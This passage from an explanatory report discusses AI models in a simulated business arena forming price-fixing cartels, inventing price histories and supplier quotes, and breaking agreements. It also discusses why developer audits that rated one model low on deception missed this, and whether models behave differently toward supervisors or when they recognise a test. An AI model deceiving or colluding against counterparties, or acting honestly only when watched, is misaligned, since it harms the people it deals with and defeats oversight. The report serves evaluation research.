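This partly fits the detectability reading. Price-fixing emails, which are easy to flag, had disappeared, while made-up price histories, which take more work to check, remained. The fit is far from perfect, because a supplier can check a false claim about agreed terms against its own emails, and anyone who reads Grok 4.7's notes can find its policy. Developers may also have trained their newer models against cartels after the earlier reports. If that training made models deceive suppliers more often, it would be displacement,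 but models were already lying to suppliers in February.

The finding of no cartels also rests on only four Arena games. If cartels formed in a third of games, as in Opus 4.8's 12 runs, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing none in four games. The result may also depend on whether another seller proposes a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations in the games with Fable 5 but started no cartels there, so it might have shown no collusion if the other sellers had never invited it.

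### The developers' own audits

Opus 5 looked much better in Anthropic's tests than in the Arena. According to TechFeed, the company reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. On Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Opus 5 scored 2.3, below Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of broken agreements and invented quotes.

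Both results can be right. If only ten of the 1,000 situations in an audit involve competition for profit, a model that deceives someone in all ten and nowhere else would have a deception rate of 1%. The standard sycophancy benchmarks failed to detect the harmful chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment for a similar reason.

Whether a model deceives may also depend on whom it is addressing. Opus 5 never denied accepting a secret tool when Zeng and Rudzicz's observer asked, yet it gave suppliers invented quotes in the Arena. A model can be candid with its supervisors and still bluff in a negotiation, so an audit that mainly tests honesty towards supervisors would miss the bluffing.

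Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people tell video games from life. This is an objection to an argument developers could make, that bluffing in a game is harmless if the model knows it is a game. The Arena results can't settle whether models can tell the difference. Running the same business with real suppliers would be a better test, provided someone checked every email before it was sent.
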